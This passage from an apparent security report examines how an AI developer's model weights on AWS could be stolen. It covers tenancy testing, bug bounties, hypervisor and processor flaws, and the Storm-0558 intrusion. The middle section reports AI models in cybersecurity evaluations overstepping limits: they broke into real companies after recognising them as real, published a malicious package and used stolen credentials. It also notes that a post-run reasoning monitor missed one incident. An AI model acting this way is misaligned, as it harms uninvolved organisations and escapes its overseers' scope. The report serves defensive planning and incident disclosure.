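Larkfield can use this exercise to decide what to ask AWS, but not to establish that any AWS employee has these powers. AWS may divide them among several people, record their use or have removed them altogether, and Larkfield needs evidence from AWS to find out. The most important question here is about the servers' memory, because an intruder there would get everything, probably without Larkfield noticing. Larkfield's limit on outgoing data would not help, since the weights would leave through AWS's network without crossing Larkfield's.

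Larkfield can rehearse some of this. It can give a tester administrator rights in its own account, have them create an unexpected identity, and time how long the staff take to notice. It can also give the staff a fictional notice saying that an AWS employee had improper access to one of the GPU servers for three days. The staff would then work out which weights were on that server, replace any passwords and keys it held, and decide which records to request from AWS. If they cannot say what was on the server, Larkfield has found a flaw in its record-keeping that it can fix without AWS.

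### The most that testing the tenancy can achieve

Let *p* be the probability that somebody steals the weights through the tenancy within a year, and *q* the probability that somebody steals them through the provider layers. If the two are independent, so that one happening makes the other neither more nor less likely, the chance that neither happens is (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The chance of at least one theft is therefore:

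1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

With invented values of *p* = 0.30 and *q* = 0.05, the total is 1 − 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.335, or 33.5%. If Larkfield repairs everything the testers found and *p* falls to 0.03, the total becomes 1 − 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.0785, or 7.85%. Even with a perfect tenancy (*p* = 0), the total would be 5%.

On these numbers the test was well worth doing, because the repairs removed more than three-quarters of the risk. But an improvement on the provider's side would now help more. Halving *q* would bring the total down to about 5.4%, while it would fall only to about 6.4% if Larkfield halved *p* again.

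The 5% floor is only as reliable as the guess for *q*, and testing the tenancy gives no information about *q*. If *q* is really 0.1%, Larkfield can almost ignore it, but if it is 20%, the total risk after all the repairs is still 22.4%. A developer that quotes a low overall risk is therefore also judging its provider's risk to be low, even if it doesn't say so.

Assuming independence makes little difference to the total. Without that assumption, the total lies between the larger of the two probabilities and their sum, which is 5% to 8% after the repairs. However, the assumption does hide some things about how thieves behave.

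Both *p* and *q* depend on who is attacking. RAND's experts rated each route separately for each class of attacker. An amateur has almost no chance of getting through a hypervisor, while a leading intelligence agency might find that easier than getting through a well-kept tenancy. A single pair of numbers averages over these attackers and may describe none of them. A developer worried about a particular state should estimate *p* and *q* for that state.

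If Larkfield closes the easy routes through its tenancy, a determined attacker may put more effort into AWS. If that raised *q* from 5% to 10%, the total after the repairs would be 12.7% rather than 7.85%. This is still far below the original 33.5%, but the improvement is smaller than the formula gives with *q* fixed at 5%.

Some thefts would involve both AWS's side and Larkfield's. An intruder could get one of Larkfield's passwords through a flaw at AWS, then log in to the tenancy and read the weights as an employee would. If *p* and *q* count only thefts that stay on one side, the formula leaves this one out. Larkfield can still defend against it, because its own alarms may detect the stolen password in use. More testing of the same design can't bring the risk below the 5% floor, but a different design, with fewer copies of the weights or a different way of holding the key, could lower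 *q*.

### How these tests go wrong

The most common trap is a scope that leaves out the weights. Suppose Larkfield's sales team needs a test report to show customers, but the engineers who run the GPU servers fear an outage, so the two groups agree to test only the public website. The testers truthfully report that they found nothing serious, but nobody has tried to reach the storage, the key or the servers. A reader of the report should check that it names all three and when it was written, since Larkfield may have copied the weights to a second provider after the test.

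Readers can also mistake a clean report on the tenancy for a clean report on the whole cloud. "No critical findings" covers only what the testers were allowed to attack, with the time and access they had. It is not evidence about AWS's hypervisor, but the hypervisor's absence from the report doesn't mean that nobody has tested it, because AWS has its own testers. Larkfield could prevent both misreadings by listing the untested layers beside the main result.

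A newer risk is that automated testers attack systems outside their scope. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that the company's models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic was measuring how well the models could hack, not testing a cloud tenancy, but a developer that uses AI agents to attack its own systems could make the same mistakes.

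Anthropic had set the models capture-the-flag exercises in environments run by Irregular, an outside evaluation firm. It told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. In fact, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines could reach the internet. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. It took passwords and keys and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, the model's written reasoning eventually identified the company as real, and it carried on.
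- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public registry for software in the Python language. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's stolen credentials to get further into its systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after noticing that the machine sat in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise.

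The break-ins needed only basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords. The two organisations that Anthropic had contacted by 30 July had not noticed them. Anthropic had not noticed either, although the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. It started looking on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

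On 9 September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, which it found in transcripts that its first search had missed. A much wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training, because the models had written that they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it concluded instead that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

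In July, Anthropic thought its models would probably have stayed off the internet if it had clearly explained which systems were in scope. Its later experiments only partly support this. When the researchers replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Mythos 5 behaved almost the same when they made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated exercise that the model could solve only by leaving its stated scope, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these simulations predict behaviour on real systems.

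If Larkfield has secured its tenancy well, the only remaining routes to the weights run through AWS. An agent told to copy the weights is then in the kind of exercise where these models most often went outside their permitted scope, and the next system it attacks may belong to AWS or to another customer.

In August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to confirm beforehand that each exercise can be solved. Larkfield cannot confirm that, because it hopes its weights cannot be reached. It can tell the agent that "no route found" is an acceptable result, and place an easier decoy within scope.

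Several of Anthropic's other practices also apply here. It asks evaluators to state the permitted targets and actions in every prompt, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. Evaluators should verify the isolation before every evaluation, monitor each run live, and end it if the agent leaves its scope. For Larkfield, isolation means a firewall that lets the agent's machine connect only to the listed accounts and to the model that drives the agent. A prompt alone would not be enough, given the 30% figure.

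The monitor should watch what the agent does on the network as well as what it writes about its plans. When Anthropic tried its newer monitors on the recorded incidents, those that block actions during a run reliably caught the behaviour. Another set, which examines the models' written reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

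Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic's investigation of its own models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has an agreement to investigate the four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR's report on Anthropic of 5 November 2026 is a separate study of how AI is speeding up the company's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

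## What outside researchers have found in the provider's layers

Customers may test only within their own tenancy, but AWS, Microsoft and Google all invite independent researchers to look for flaws beyond it. Researchers have escaped from virtual machines and obtained the keys to other customers' databases. Providers keep most results of their own tests private, so these findings are some of the best public evidence on how well the shared layers keep customers apart.

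### How an outsider gets permission

A vulnerability disclosure programme gives people a place to report a flaw and rules to follow while they look for one. A bug bounty also pays them. Some companies run contests with a fixed target and larger prizes.

Researchers need legal cover as well. Companies offer it through a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action over research done in good faith. As of 20 November 2026, Microsoft promises in its *Bounty Program Guidelines* not to sue researchers or report them to law enforcement over accidental or good-faith breaches of its rules. It also treats research that follows the rules as authorised under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Microsoft alone decides whether a breach was in good faith, and it advises anyone in doubt to ask first.

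AWS makes a similar promise, but keeps the right to act against people who get into another customer's environment without authorisation. A researcher who wants to show that one AWS customer can reach another's environment should therefore use two accounts of their own. A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, so an AI developer could still sue a researcher who accidentally accessed its files on AWS.

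Neither company's programme covers attacks on data centres or attempts to deceive employees, and AWS permanently disqualifies anyone who tries either. These researchers, like customers, therefore may not test the provider's buildings or staff unless it specially authorises them.

### What each provider accepts

Microsoft used to define a separate scope for each product in its bounty programme, so a researcher could find a serious flaw in a service outside those scopes and earn nothing. It changed this in December 2025 with a policy it calls "in scope by default", announced in *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research*. Any critical flaw with a direct and demonstrable impact on Microsoft's online services can earn an award under the policy, including flaws in open-source code and other companies' software. New services qualify as soon as Microsoft releases them.

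The change matters for AI hosting because a GPU server runs a lot of code that the cloud provider did not write, such as the chip maker's drivers. The researcher still has to show that the bug affects a Microsoft service, and a bug in the open-source code alone does not usually qualify.

Microsoft paid over $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports between July 2025 and June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026). That is about $7,900 a report. The new policy accounted for more than 300 of the reports and over $800,000 of the payments, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. That is about $2,700 a report, so flaws in the newly covered services have so far earned much less than average. The totals include Microsoft's desktop products as well as its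 cloud, so the number of flaws in Azure's shared layers can't be worked out from them.

Zero Day Quest is Microsoft's contest for finding flaws in its cloud and AI services. Any researcher could enter the first stage, which ran from 4 August to 4 October 2025 and offered higher awards than usual for chosen types of flaw (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft then invited up to 45 people to work beside its engineers at its Redmond headquarters in spring 2026. They qualified through their first-stage earnings or earlier critical findings in cloud or AI products. Researchers submitted nearly 700 reports, and Microsoft awarded $2.3 million. The flaws included cross-tenant access, according to SC Media's *Microsoft awards $2.3 million in Zero Day Quest hacking contest*, though the researchers worked in environments that Microsoft had authorised.

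Microsoft also runs the Azure Security Lab, a set of dedicated cloud hosts isolated from its customers. The isolation removes providers' main objection to attacks on their infrastructure, which is the risk to other customers. Windows Central's *Microsoft inviting select users to 'come and do their worst'* reported a top award of $300,000 for the lab's challenges when it opened. Microsoft still referred researchers to its current challenges in October 2026.

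AWS accepts reports through HackerOne, a company that runs disclosure programmes for others. Researchers may look for flaws in the S3 service itself, which Larkfield's testers could not test. They may go only as far as needed to demonstrate a flaw. If they come across anyone's data, including proprietary information, they must stop and report it at once. They must report any finding within 72 hours.

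AWS does not pay for these reports. In the July 2025 version of its HackerOne policy, AWS mentioned only non-monetary rewards, such as credit at a merchandise shop. When the programme began, some researchers were disappointed that it did not pay bounties, according to The Stack's *AWS launches first public Vulnerability Disclosure Program*. At the time, Amazon's separate scheme for its shop and devices paid up to $25,000.

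A single report may lead AWS to fix more than one flaw. Albin Vattakattu, who oversees AWS's vulnerability disclosure programme, told Wu of HackerOne that after every validated report AWS checks whether the same problem exists elsewhere in its infrastructure. Wu's article, *3 Principles for Modern VDPs*, is partly advertising because AWS is a HackerOne customer, and she gives no figures for how many further flaws the checks find.

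Google's cloud bug bounty covers, in principle, any Google Cloud product or web service that handles "reasonably sensitive user data", according to a March 2025 copy of the *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*. It does not authorise researchers to test applications that Google's customers have built.

Google also runs a contest, kvmCTF, to find unknown flaws in its hypervisor (Google, 2024). Google Cloud uses KVM, a part of the Linux operating system that lets a computer host virtual machines. According to Dark Reading, participants book a time slot, log in to a virtual machine on a real server and try to break into the host beneath it. Those who succeed get a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. Flaws in QEMU, a program that often works alongside KVM and imitates the rest of a computer's hardware, don't count.

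The table lists some payments for flaws that could help a thief reach model weights. Pwn2Own is a hacking contest run by the Zero Day Initiative, which is independent of the three cloud providers.

| Programme | Flaw | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Azure bounty | Critical flaw that lets an attacker run code or gain extra privileges | $40,000 for a complete report |
| Microsoft, Azure bounty | Leak of keys from Key Vault, Azure's key service | Normal award plus 40% |
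| Microsoft, identity bounty | Flaws in the systems that check who is signing in | $375 to $100,000 |
| Google's cloud bounty | Breach of one customer's data by another | Up to $50,000, according to SecurityWeek |
| Google's cloud bounty | Most serious flaws | $101,010 at launch, according to Google Cloud |
| kvmCTF | Full escape from a virtual machine | $250,000 |
| Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 | Escape from KVM | $50,000 |
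| Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 | Escape from Hyper-V Client, Microsoft's desktop hypervisor | $250,000 |
| AWS disclosure programme | Any | No money |

The payments depend on the type of flaw, not on what a thief could take with it. If Microsoft classed a leak of customers' keys as a critical information disclosure, the normal award would be $12,000, or $16,800 with the 40% supplement. One of those keys might protect weights that cost tens of millions of dollars to train. Microsoft can pay more at its discretion. Still, a researcher motivated by money has little reason to spend a year on the key service for the listed price, though a state that wants the weights may find the effort worthwhile.

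### Flaws in services that customers share

ChaosDB is one of the best-known cross-tenant vulnerabilities, flaws that let one cloud customer reach another customer's data or machines. Researchers at the security company Wiz found it in August 2021 in Cosmos DB, a database service on Azure. They started from a notebook, a tool for running small programs next to a database. A mistake in its set-up let them become administrator of the container it ran in. They then removed the firewall rules around the container, collected certificates belonging to Microsoft's internal systems, and used these to get the main keys to other customers' databases. Anyone with such a key could read, change or delete the data.

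Microsoft had added the notebooks in 2019 and switched them on widely in February 2021, so the flaw had probably been open for at least months. Microsoft disabled the notebooks within 48 hours of Wiz's report. It paid Wiz $40,000, said it had found no sign that anyone else had used the flaw, and told the customers it thought were exposed to replace their keys.

Microsoft now bars researchers from going further once they have proven a flaw. That rule would probably have stopped this research at the faulty container, and a developer reading the resulting notice might have seen only a minor container bug.

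Wiz did not need a cloud provider's consent for a later finding, because it could work on its own copy of the software. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives containers access to a machine's GPUs, and many AI services depend on it. Whenever a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host with administrator rights. In July 2025, Wiz disclosed that an attacker could take control of the host by putting a malicious file in a container, along with a setting that made the helper load it. The build file for such a container needed only three lines. The flaw affected versions up to 1.17.7, and NVIDIA fixed it in the next release.

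An attacker's access would have depended on who ran the host. If a provider ran several customers' containers on one GPU machine, a malicious customer could have read the others' models. If a developer like Larkfield ran the toolkit inside its own virtual machine, an attacker would first have had to get a container onto that machine, and would then have controlled only that virtual machine, including any weights in its memory. The provider is responsible for the patch in the first case and Larkfield in the second, so a developer needs to know which arrangement it has.

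AWS published notices in 2026 about flaws in its newer AI products. One of them, *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), describes a flaw in Bedrock AgentCore, which runs AI agents for customers. A signed-in user could run an agent's tools directly, bypassing the model and the security checks attached to it. AWS said the impact was limited to the tools set up for that agent, so the flaw weakened a customer's control over its own agent but not the separation between customers.

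AWS's *CVE-2026-87912 and CVE-2026-87913* (2026) describes a flaw closer to what a weight thief would need. A plugin for AWS's security-testing agent did not check who owned the S3 bucket it was using, so an outsider might have obtained the private source code a customer had submitted for scanning, along with any passwords or keys in it. The mistake was in the plugin, not in S3, but the stolen passwords or keys could have let the thief log in to the customer's tenancy like an employee.

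### Flaws in the hypervisor and the processor

KVM is open source, so anyone can search it for flaws on their own computer. *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* describes Januscape, a KVM flaw that lets a virtual machine break out into the host on both AMD and Intel processors. The payment equals the kvmCTF contest's prize for a full escape, so it probably came through that contest.

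The flaw had been in Linux for 16 years before anyone publicly reported it. Intelligence agencies don't report the flaws they want to use, so outsiders can't tell whether one of them found Januscape earlier. Google and other providers modify the software they run, so an attack that succeeds on a contest machine may need more work to succeed in their clouds.

An attacker needs a virtual machine on the same host as a particular target to use such an escape against it. Getting one is hard on the largest GPU servers, where one customer's virtual machine often takes up all the hardware, but easier on the smaller machines around them. If Larkfield's build system runs on an ordinary virtual machine on the same host as a stranger's, an escape like Januscape could let the stranger change the program that loads the weights. A developer can reduce this risk by paying for dedicated hosts for its build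 system and administrative machines too.

Processors can leak data between virtual machines even if the hypervisor has no such bug. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its fast internal memory. A hostile program can sometimes work out secrets from those traces.

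L1TF, a flaw of this kind in older Intel processors, became public in 2018, and cloud providers added defences. In *Rain* (2025), researchers at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam showed that these defences were incomplete. Their attack, L1TF Reloaded, makes the hypervisor pull chosen data into the fast memory, then uses the old flaw to read it. On Google Cloud, they extracted a web server's private encryption key from another virtual machine on the same host. Both virtual machines belonged to the researchers, and Google had given them a physical machine with no other customers on it. According to a headline that Arghire cites at SecurityWeek, Google paid them about $150,000, well above the programme's top award at launch.

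The researchers tried the same attack on AWS. They could read some of the hypervisor's data but nothing from other customers' machines, because AWS had added further protections. This is unusually good evidence about a closed layer, since outsiders tried the same attack on two providers and found that one protected its customers' data better. But it covers only one attack on an old generation of processors, and the newer Intel and AMD processors in most current AI servers do not have the L1TF flaw that the attack exploits.

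Newer processors are also vulnerable. In *VMScape* (2025), researchers at ETH Zurich used a virtual machine to manipulate the guesses the processor made while running QEMU on the host. This let them read QEMU's memory, including a disk encryption key. They did this on their own machines, with Linux's standard defences switched on. The attack worked on every generation of AMD's Zen processors, first sold in 2017, and on some Intel processors. Linux developers released a fix that clears the processor's stored guesses before QEMU runs. Google uses its own replacement for QEMU, so the attack does not transfer directly to its cloud.

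On one AMD processor, the attack read about 32 bytes a second. Copying Larkfield's 2 terabytes of weights at that speed would take nearly 2,000 years. But an encryption key is often only 32 bytes long, so a thief who found one could read it in about a second. Larkfield's limit on outgoing data would not catch this because the key is so small. If the provider's software holds keys in the host's memory, a slow leak there could be as serious as a fast one.

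### Where the research has to stop

None of this research shows whether an intruder could go on to steal a developer's weights. If a researcher escaped from a virtual machine at the provider that hosts Larkfield, a thief in the same position would still have to find the machines that hold the weights, get into them, and move 2 terabytes out before anyone noticed. The researcher may not try any of these steps, and Microsoft kept its ban on extracting model weights even for Zero Day Quest.

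The rules also make it hard to learn whether the provider would have noticed an attack. A researcher who stops right after breaking out gives the security staff little time to react, and an attack on a contest server tests the software but not the people who watch the live service. After a report, the provider can check its records to see whether the research set off an alarm and whether anyone else had used the flaw. Microsoft looked for other intruders after ChaosDB. A developer can reasonably ask its provider about both after any serious escape.

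The number of published flaws is also a poor way to compare providers. AWS normally issues a public identifier for a flaw only if customers must act or the flaw is likely to become public anyway. If AWS can repair a hypervisor flaw by itself and the finder stays quiet, customers may never hear of it. Microsoft requires researchers to keep reports confidential until it has fixed the flaw, and to withhold details that would help attackers for another 30 days. Researchers who set Microsoft a deadline lose their right to a bounty. These rules protect customers during repairs, but they mean that a low count of published flaws may reflect less disclosure rather than fewer flaws.

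Larger bug bounties attract more researchers, so a provider that pays well may have a longer list of reported flaws than one that pays little and has weaker software. Changes in a single provider's reports over time are a better sign of its security. If outsiders keep finding the same sort of flaw in different services, the provider is fixing individual bugs without removing their cause.

The findings help most in estimating *q*, the chance that somebody steals the weights through the provider layers, when the attacker is strong. Small teams from universities and security firms, working within the rules or on their own machines, found ways through the hypervisor, the processor and a shared database service. A leading intelligence agency has more people, can attack live systems, and can save what it finds for years. A developer that wants protection from such an agency should assume that the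 agency already has an escape nobody has reported, and should ask the provider what the agency would reach next and how soon someone would notice.

AI models are getting better at finding flaws, which may be changing the balance between researchers and thieves. ITPro reports that researchers with AI tools are finding more flaws than ever, while some programmes struggle with the volume of reports, many of them worthless. Microsoft now threatens to suspend people who submit large numbers of reports that no human has checked. Thieves can use the same tools, and a provider that takes weeks to sort through its queue gives them more time to find flaws that researchers have already reported.

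## How state hackers have entered cloud providers' own systems

A researcher who breaks out of a virtual machine at Microsoft has to stop and write a report, but a hacker working for a government can carry on towards the weights. The case for worrying about this difference has three steps:

1. Developers and the testers they hire obey the provider's rules, since breaking them can mean losing the account or facing prosecution.
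2. State hackers have no account worth protecting, and they usually work from a country that won't extradite them. They can deceive the provider's engineers, log in with leaked passwords and move from one internal machine to the next.
3. Customers therefore never rehearse a whole class of attack, though the provider's own testers may.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that states use such attacks often or that one would reach a developer's weights. Real intrusions are better evidence on both points.

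### What holds a state back

A state that ignores the provider's rules still has reasons to limit its attacks. A previously unknown flaw can take skilled people months to find, and the provider will repair it once someone notices the attack, so it makes sense for a state to save its best tools for a few targets. If the victim identifies the attacker, the victim's government can respond with sanctions, criminal charges or hacking of its own. Lee argues in *Dark models* (2026) that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. If that is right, the fear of retaliation will restrain states less than it used to.

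A state that wants a capable model may also be able to get one more cheaply through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models this way. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the companies sent millions of requests through pools of paid accounts and intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. Distillation yields only an approximate copy, so it reduces the incentive to steal the weights without removing it.

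### The stolen Microsoft signing key

In May 2023, a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, began reading other people's mail on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a US government panel, with members from industry, that investigated major cyber incidents.

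When someone signs in to their mail, Microsoft's identity system issues a token that the mail service accepts in place of a password. The identity system signs each token with a secret key, and the mail service checks the signature. Anyone who has the key can create valid tokens for other people without knowing their passwords.

Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but the company replaced these keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after a large outage linked to the manual process. It had no alarm for keys that were too old, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

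Hackers used a Microsoft consumer key to open the mail of businesses and governments, which should not have been possible. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traces the failure to 2018, when the company began publishing the details of consumer and business keys in one shared list. Its software library checked that a signature was genuine, but not that the key was the right kind for the account. When the mail system began using the shared list in 2022, its developers wrongly assumed that the library made both checks.

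The Board found that the key and the flaw together gave Storm-0558 access to "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world". The group used that access against 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. Its victims included the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, and could read some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Microsoft believes the group was selective, weighing the information it wanted against the risk of detection.

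The key could also have opened other applications that relied on Microsoft's sign-in system, including some built by other companies, though Microsoft is confident that the group used it only on Exchange Online. The Board did not find that the key would have unlocked files or encryption keys that customers stored on Azure, so the breach did not come close to exposing model weights. But an AI developer's email can contain passwords and descriptions of its systems, which would help a thief plan a further attack.

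### How a customer noticed

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. On 15 June 2023, the department's security staff saw unusual access to its mail. The next day they received several alerts from a rule they had written to detect unfamiliar applications opening mailboxes, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft.

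For the next ten days, Microsoft assumed that the group had stolen passwords or broken into employees' devices. On 26 June, Microsoft realised that its own identity system had never issued the tokens. When it revoked the key, Storm-0558 lost access and almost immediately switched to phishing for the same mailboxes.

The rule depended on a log of every time someone opened a mail item, which Microsoft then sold only with a more expensive licence. Few if any of the other victims had the log. Microsoft told the Commerce Department about the intrusion a week after the State Department's discovery. It switched on the log for Commerce but could not supply past entries, because it had never collected them.

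The US cybersecurity agency CISA judged that the group could not have avoided leaving traces in this log. The victims were lucky that the forged tokens still had to go through the ordinary mail service. A theft through the hypervisor might leave no such traces.

### What nobody established

By the end of the Board's review, Microsoft still did not know how or when Storm-0558 got the key. It had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including that an insider had stolen the key and that a quantum computer had broken the encryption.

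In September 2023, Microsoft announced a probable explanation. The signing system had crashed in April 2021, it said, and a record of the crash had accidentally included the key. Staff had moved the record to a less protected network, where the group could have reached it through an engineer's account. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of a crash record containing the key, and told the Board so in November, but did not correct its public account until March 2024. Its leading hypothesis was still that the group had stolen the key through the engineer's account after an operational error.

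Microsoft did know how Storm-0558 had taken over that account. In 2020, it bought Affirmed Networks, a company that worked on mobile-phone networks. Microsoft believes the group had already broken into an Affirmed engineer's device. Microsoft then gave the engineer a company login, and the group used the infected device to capture a token and enter Microsoft's corporate network as the engineer. Between April and August 2021, the group looked for documents about how Microsoft managed Azure and identities. Microsoft thinks the 2021 and 2023 intrusions are connected, but has no direct evidence.

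The Board considered an unexplained loss of a key far more serious than an explained one, because the company cannot know whether it has closed the route the attackers used. The Board also left open whether the group had taken other keys.

Microsoft has since fixed the faulty check and replaced its other signing keys. It says in *Securing our future* (2025) that it devoted the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to security for 11 months. Joyce (2024), who sat on the Board that criticised Microsoft, also credits the company with "significant effort" in *Cyber Safety Review Board*. A customer would still need to see what results this effort has produced.

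The same attack would have been harder at some other providers. The Board found that Google records most of the sign-in tokens it issues in a database, so a forged token has no matching entry. AWS requires a separate signature for each request, and each signature is valid only for a specific action. These protections are reasons not to treat Microsoft's failure as typical, but they work only against this kind of forgery.

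A group that the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service also got into Microsoft. The company disclosed in January 2024 that the hackers had read sensitive corporate email, and nearly two months later that they had reached some of its source code and internal systems. The Board did not investigate this intrusion, and did not say whether the group could have reached customers' machines from there.

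### Whether a permitted test would have caught Storm-0558

| Weakness | Could a customer have found it by testing? |
|---|---|
| An infected device at a company Microsoft had bought | No. Customers may not attack the provider's staff or their equipment. |
| The theft of the signing key | No. It happened inside Microsoft's systems, and even Microsoft could not reconstruct it. |
| The mail service's failure to reject consumer keys | Very unlikely. CISA could not reproduce the forged token without the key. |
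| Customers' failure to notice strange access to their mail | Yes. A customer could open its own mailboxes through an unfamiliar application and see whether anyone noticed. |

CISA ran a version of the last test during its investigation, generating its own tokens and using them to copy mail through the same interface the hackers had used. A customer that had tried this beforehand would have learned that it lacked the necessary log and could have decided whether to pay for it.

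The State Department's success therefore supports testing the tenancy, even against an attacker who comes through the provider. But the group had been reading mail for weeks before the department's alarm limited the damage, and a response that slow would come far too late to stop a theft of weights.

### Hypervisor flaws that attackers found before the vendor

On 4 March 2025, Broadcom released patches for three flaws that attackers were already exploiting in VMware products, including ESXi, a hypervisor that many companies run on their own servers. Rapid7 (2025) stresses that an attacker first needs administrator rights on a virtual machine running on the affected hypervisor. That is a real obstacle at a company that runs its own servers, but at a host that rents virtual machines to the public, an attacker can get those rights by becoming a customer.

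Microsoft's threat intelligence team reported the flaws to Broadcom. Neither company named the attacker or the victim, according to Kaspersky's *Three VMware vulnerabilities*. In *The Great VM Escape*, the security company Huntress describes a December 2025 intrusion in which hackers used a toolkit to escape from a virtual machine. Huntress has moderate confidence that the toolkit exploits the same three flaws. SecurityWeek reports that timestamps date one component to November 2023 and the exploit itself to about February 2024, which suggests that someone may have had a working attack more than a year before the repair.

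The toolkit worked on 155 builds of ESXi. After escaping the virtual machine, it installed a hidden program on the host that exchanged files and commands with the virtual machines through VMware's internal channel, which firewalls do not monitor. On a shared host, a thief could use such a program to pull another customer's data into the thief's own virtual machine and send it out from there, bypassing any limit on that customer's outgoing data.

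This is weaker evidence about states than the Microsoft case. Huntress found notes in simplified Chinese and inferred a well-resourced developer in a Chinese-speaking region, but The Hacker News (2026) cautions that nobody knows who is behind the toolkit. Huntress thought the December intrusion might have ended in ransomware, and Arete, another security company, reports that ransomware gangs now use one of the flaws. The toolkit may have passed from a state to criminals, or criminals may have had it all along. An AI developer that expects attacks only from criminals therefore can't assume that they are unable to escape a hypervisor.

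An ordinary penetration test would almost certainly have missed these flaws before March 2025, even if the provider had lifted its ban on testing the hypervisor. Testers with a few weeks mostly look for known weaknesses and common mistakes, and nobody had published these flaws.

The ban matters more for testing what happens after an escape. A company that owns its ESXi servers can give a tester control of one, then measure how far the tester gets and whether anyone notices. It can do this without knowing which flaw a real intruder would use. A tenant can't run this test on a provider's host, so it can't find out how much damage one hypervisor flaw would do.

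### The objection that stolen passwords are easier

States can often break into a customer's cloud systems without a flaw in the provider, by phishing an employee, buying a stolen password or exploiting a badly configured server. Customers are free to test for all of these. If this is how states usually get in, a developer should worry more about its own accounts than about its provider's hypervisor.

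Even the cases above give this objection some support. The intruders in the Huntress case had a sophisticated escape tool, yet probably entered through a compromised VPN, which lets employees connect to a company's network from outside. Storm-0558 turned to phishing as soon as it lost the key. Microsoft's investigators first assumed that passwords or devices had been stolen, presumably because that is what they usually find.

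Counts of known intrusions probably understate how often attackers get inside the providers themselves. A login with a stolen password usually appears in the customer's logs, but an intruder inside the provider may leave traces that only the provider can see. The State Department detected Storm-0558 in 2023 because it had paid for a log that most victims lacked. Without that log, the intrusion might have lasted much longer and might never have been counted.

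When cloud customers secure their own accounts better, the provider can become the cheaper target for a state. Suppose, using invented figures, that breaking into one ordinary tenancy costs a state $5 million, and breaking into the provider costs $50 million but gives access to every tenant. The provider is then the cheaper target only if the state wants data from more than ten customers. If all the customers improve their defences until each tenancy costs $20 million to break into, the provider is cheaper for three customers or more.

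A state can't safely use all of that access, because each additional victim makes detection more likely. Storm-0558 could have opened almost any mailbox but opened only a few hundred. This is less of a constraint for a state seeking frontier model weights, because it has only a handful of developers to target, and several of them rent from the same cloud providers.

The objection is right for a developer with careless permissions or no alarms, which should fix those problems first. It is much weaker for a developer that has fixed them and considers a leading intelligence agency a likely attacker. The frequency of password theft elsewhere doesn't show that this developer's provider is more secure than the developer itself.

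### Whether anyone has stolen weights this way

Nobody has publicly reported a theft of frontier model weights through a cloud provider's own systems. Reuters journalist Alper writes in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that there are few known cases of malicious actors stealing weights by any route. Around the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' China committee, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors. The companies did not immediately comment.

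How reassuring this silence is depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Suppose someone thought there was a 10% chance that such a theft had already happened. If the public would hear about four thefts in five, the lack of a report should reduce that estimate to about 2%:

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 0.022

If the public would hear about only one theft in five, the estimate should fall only to about 8%:

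(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) ≈ 0.082

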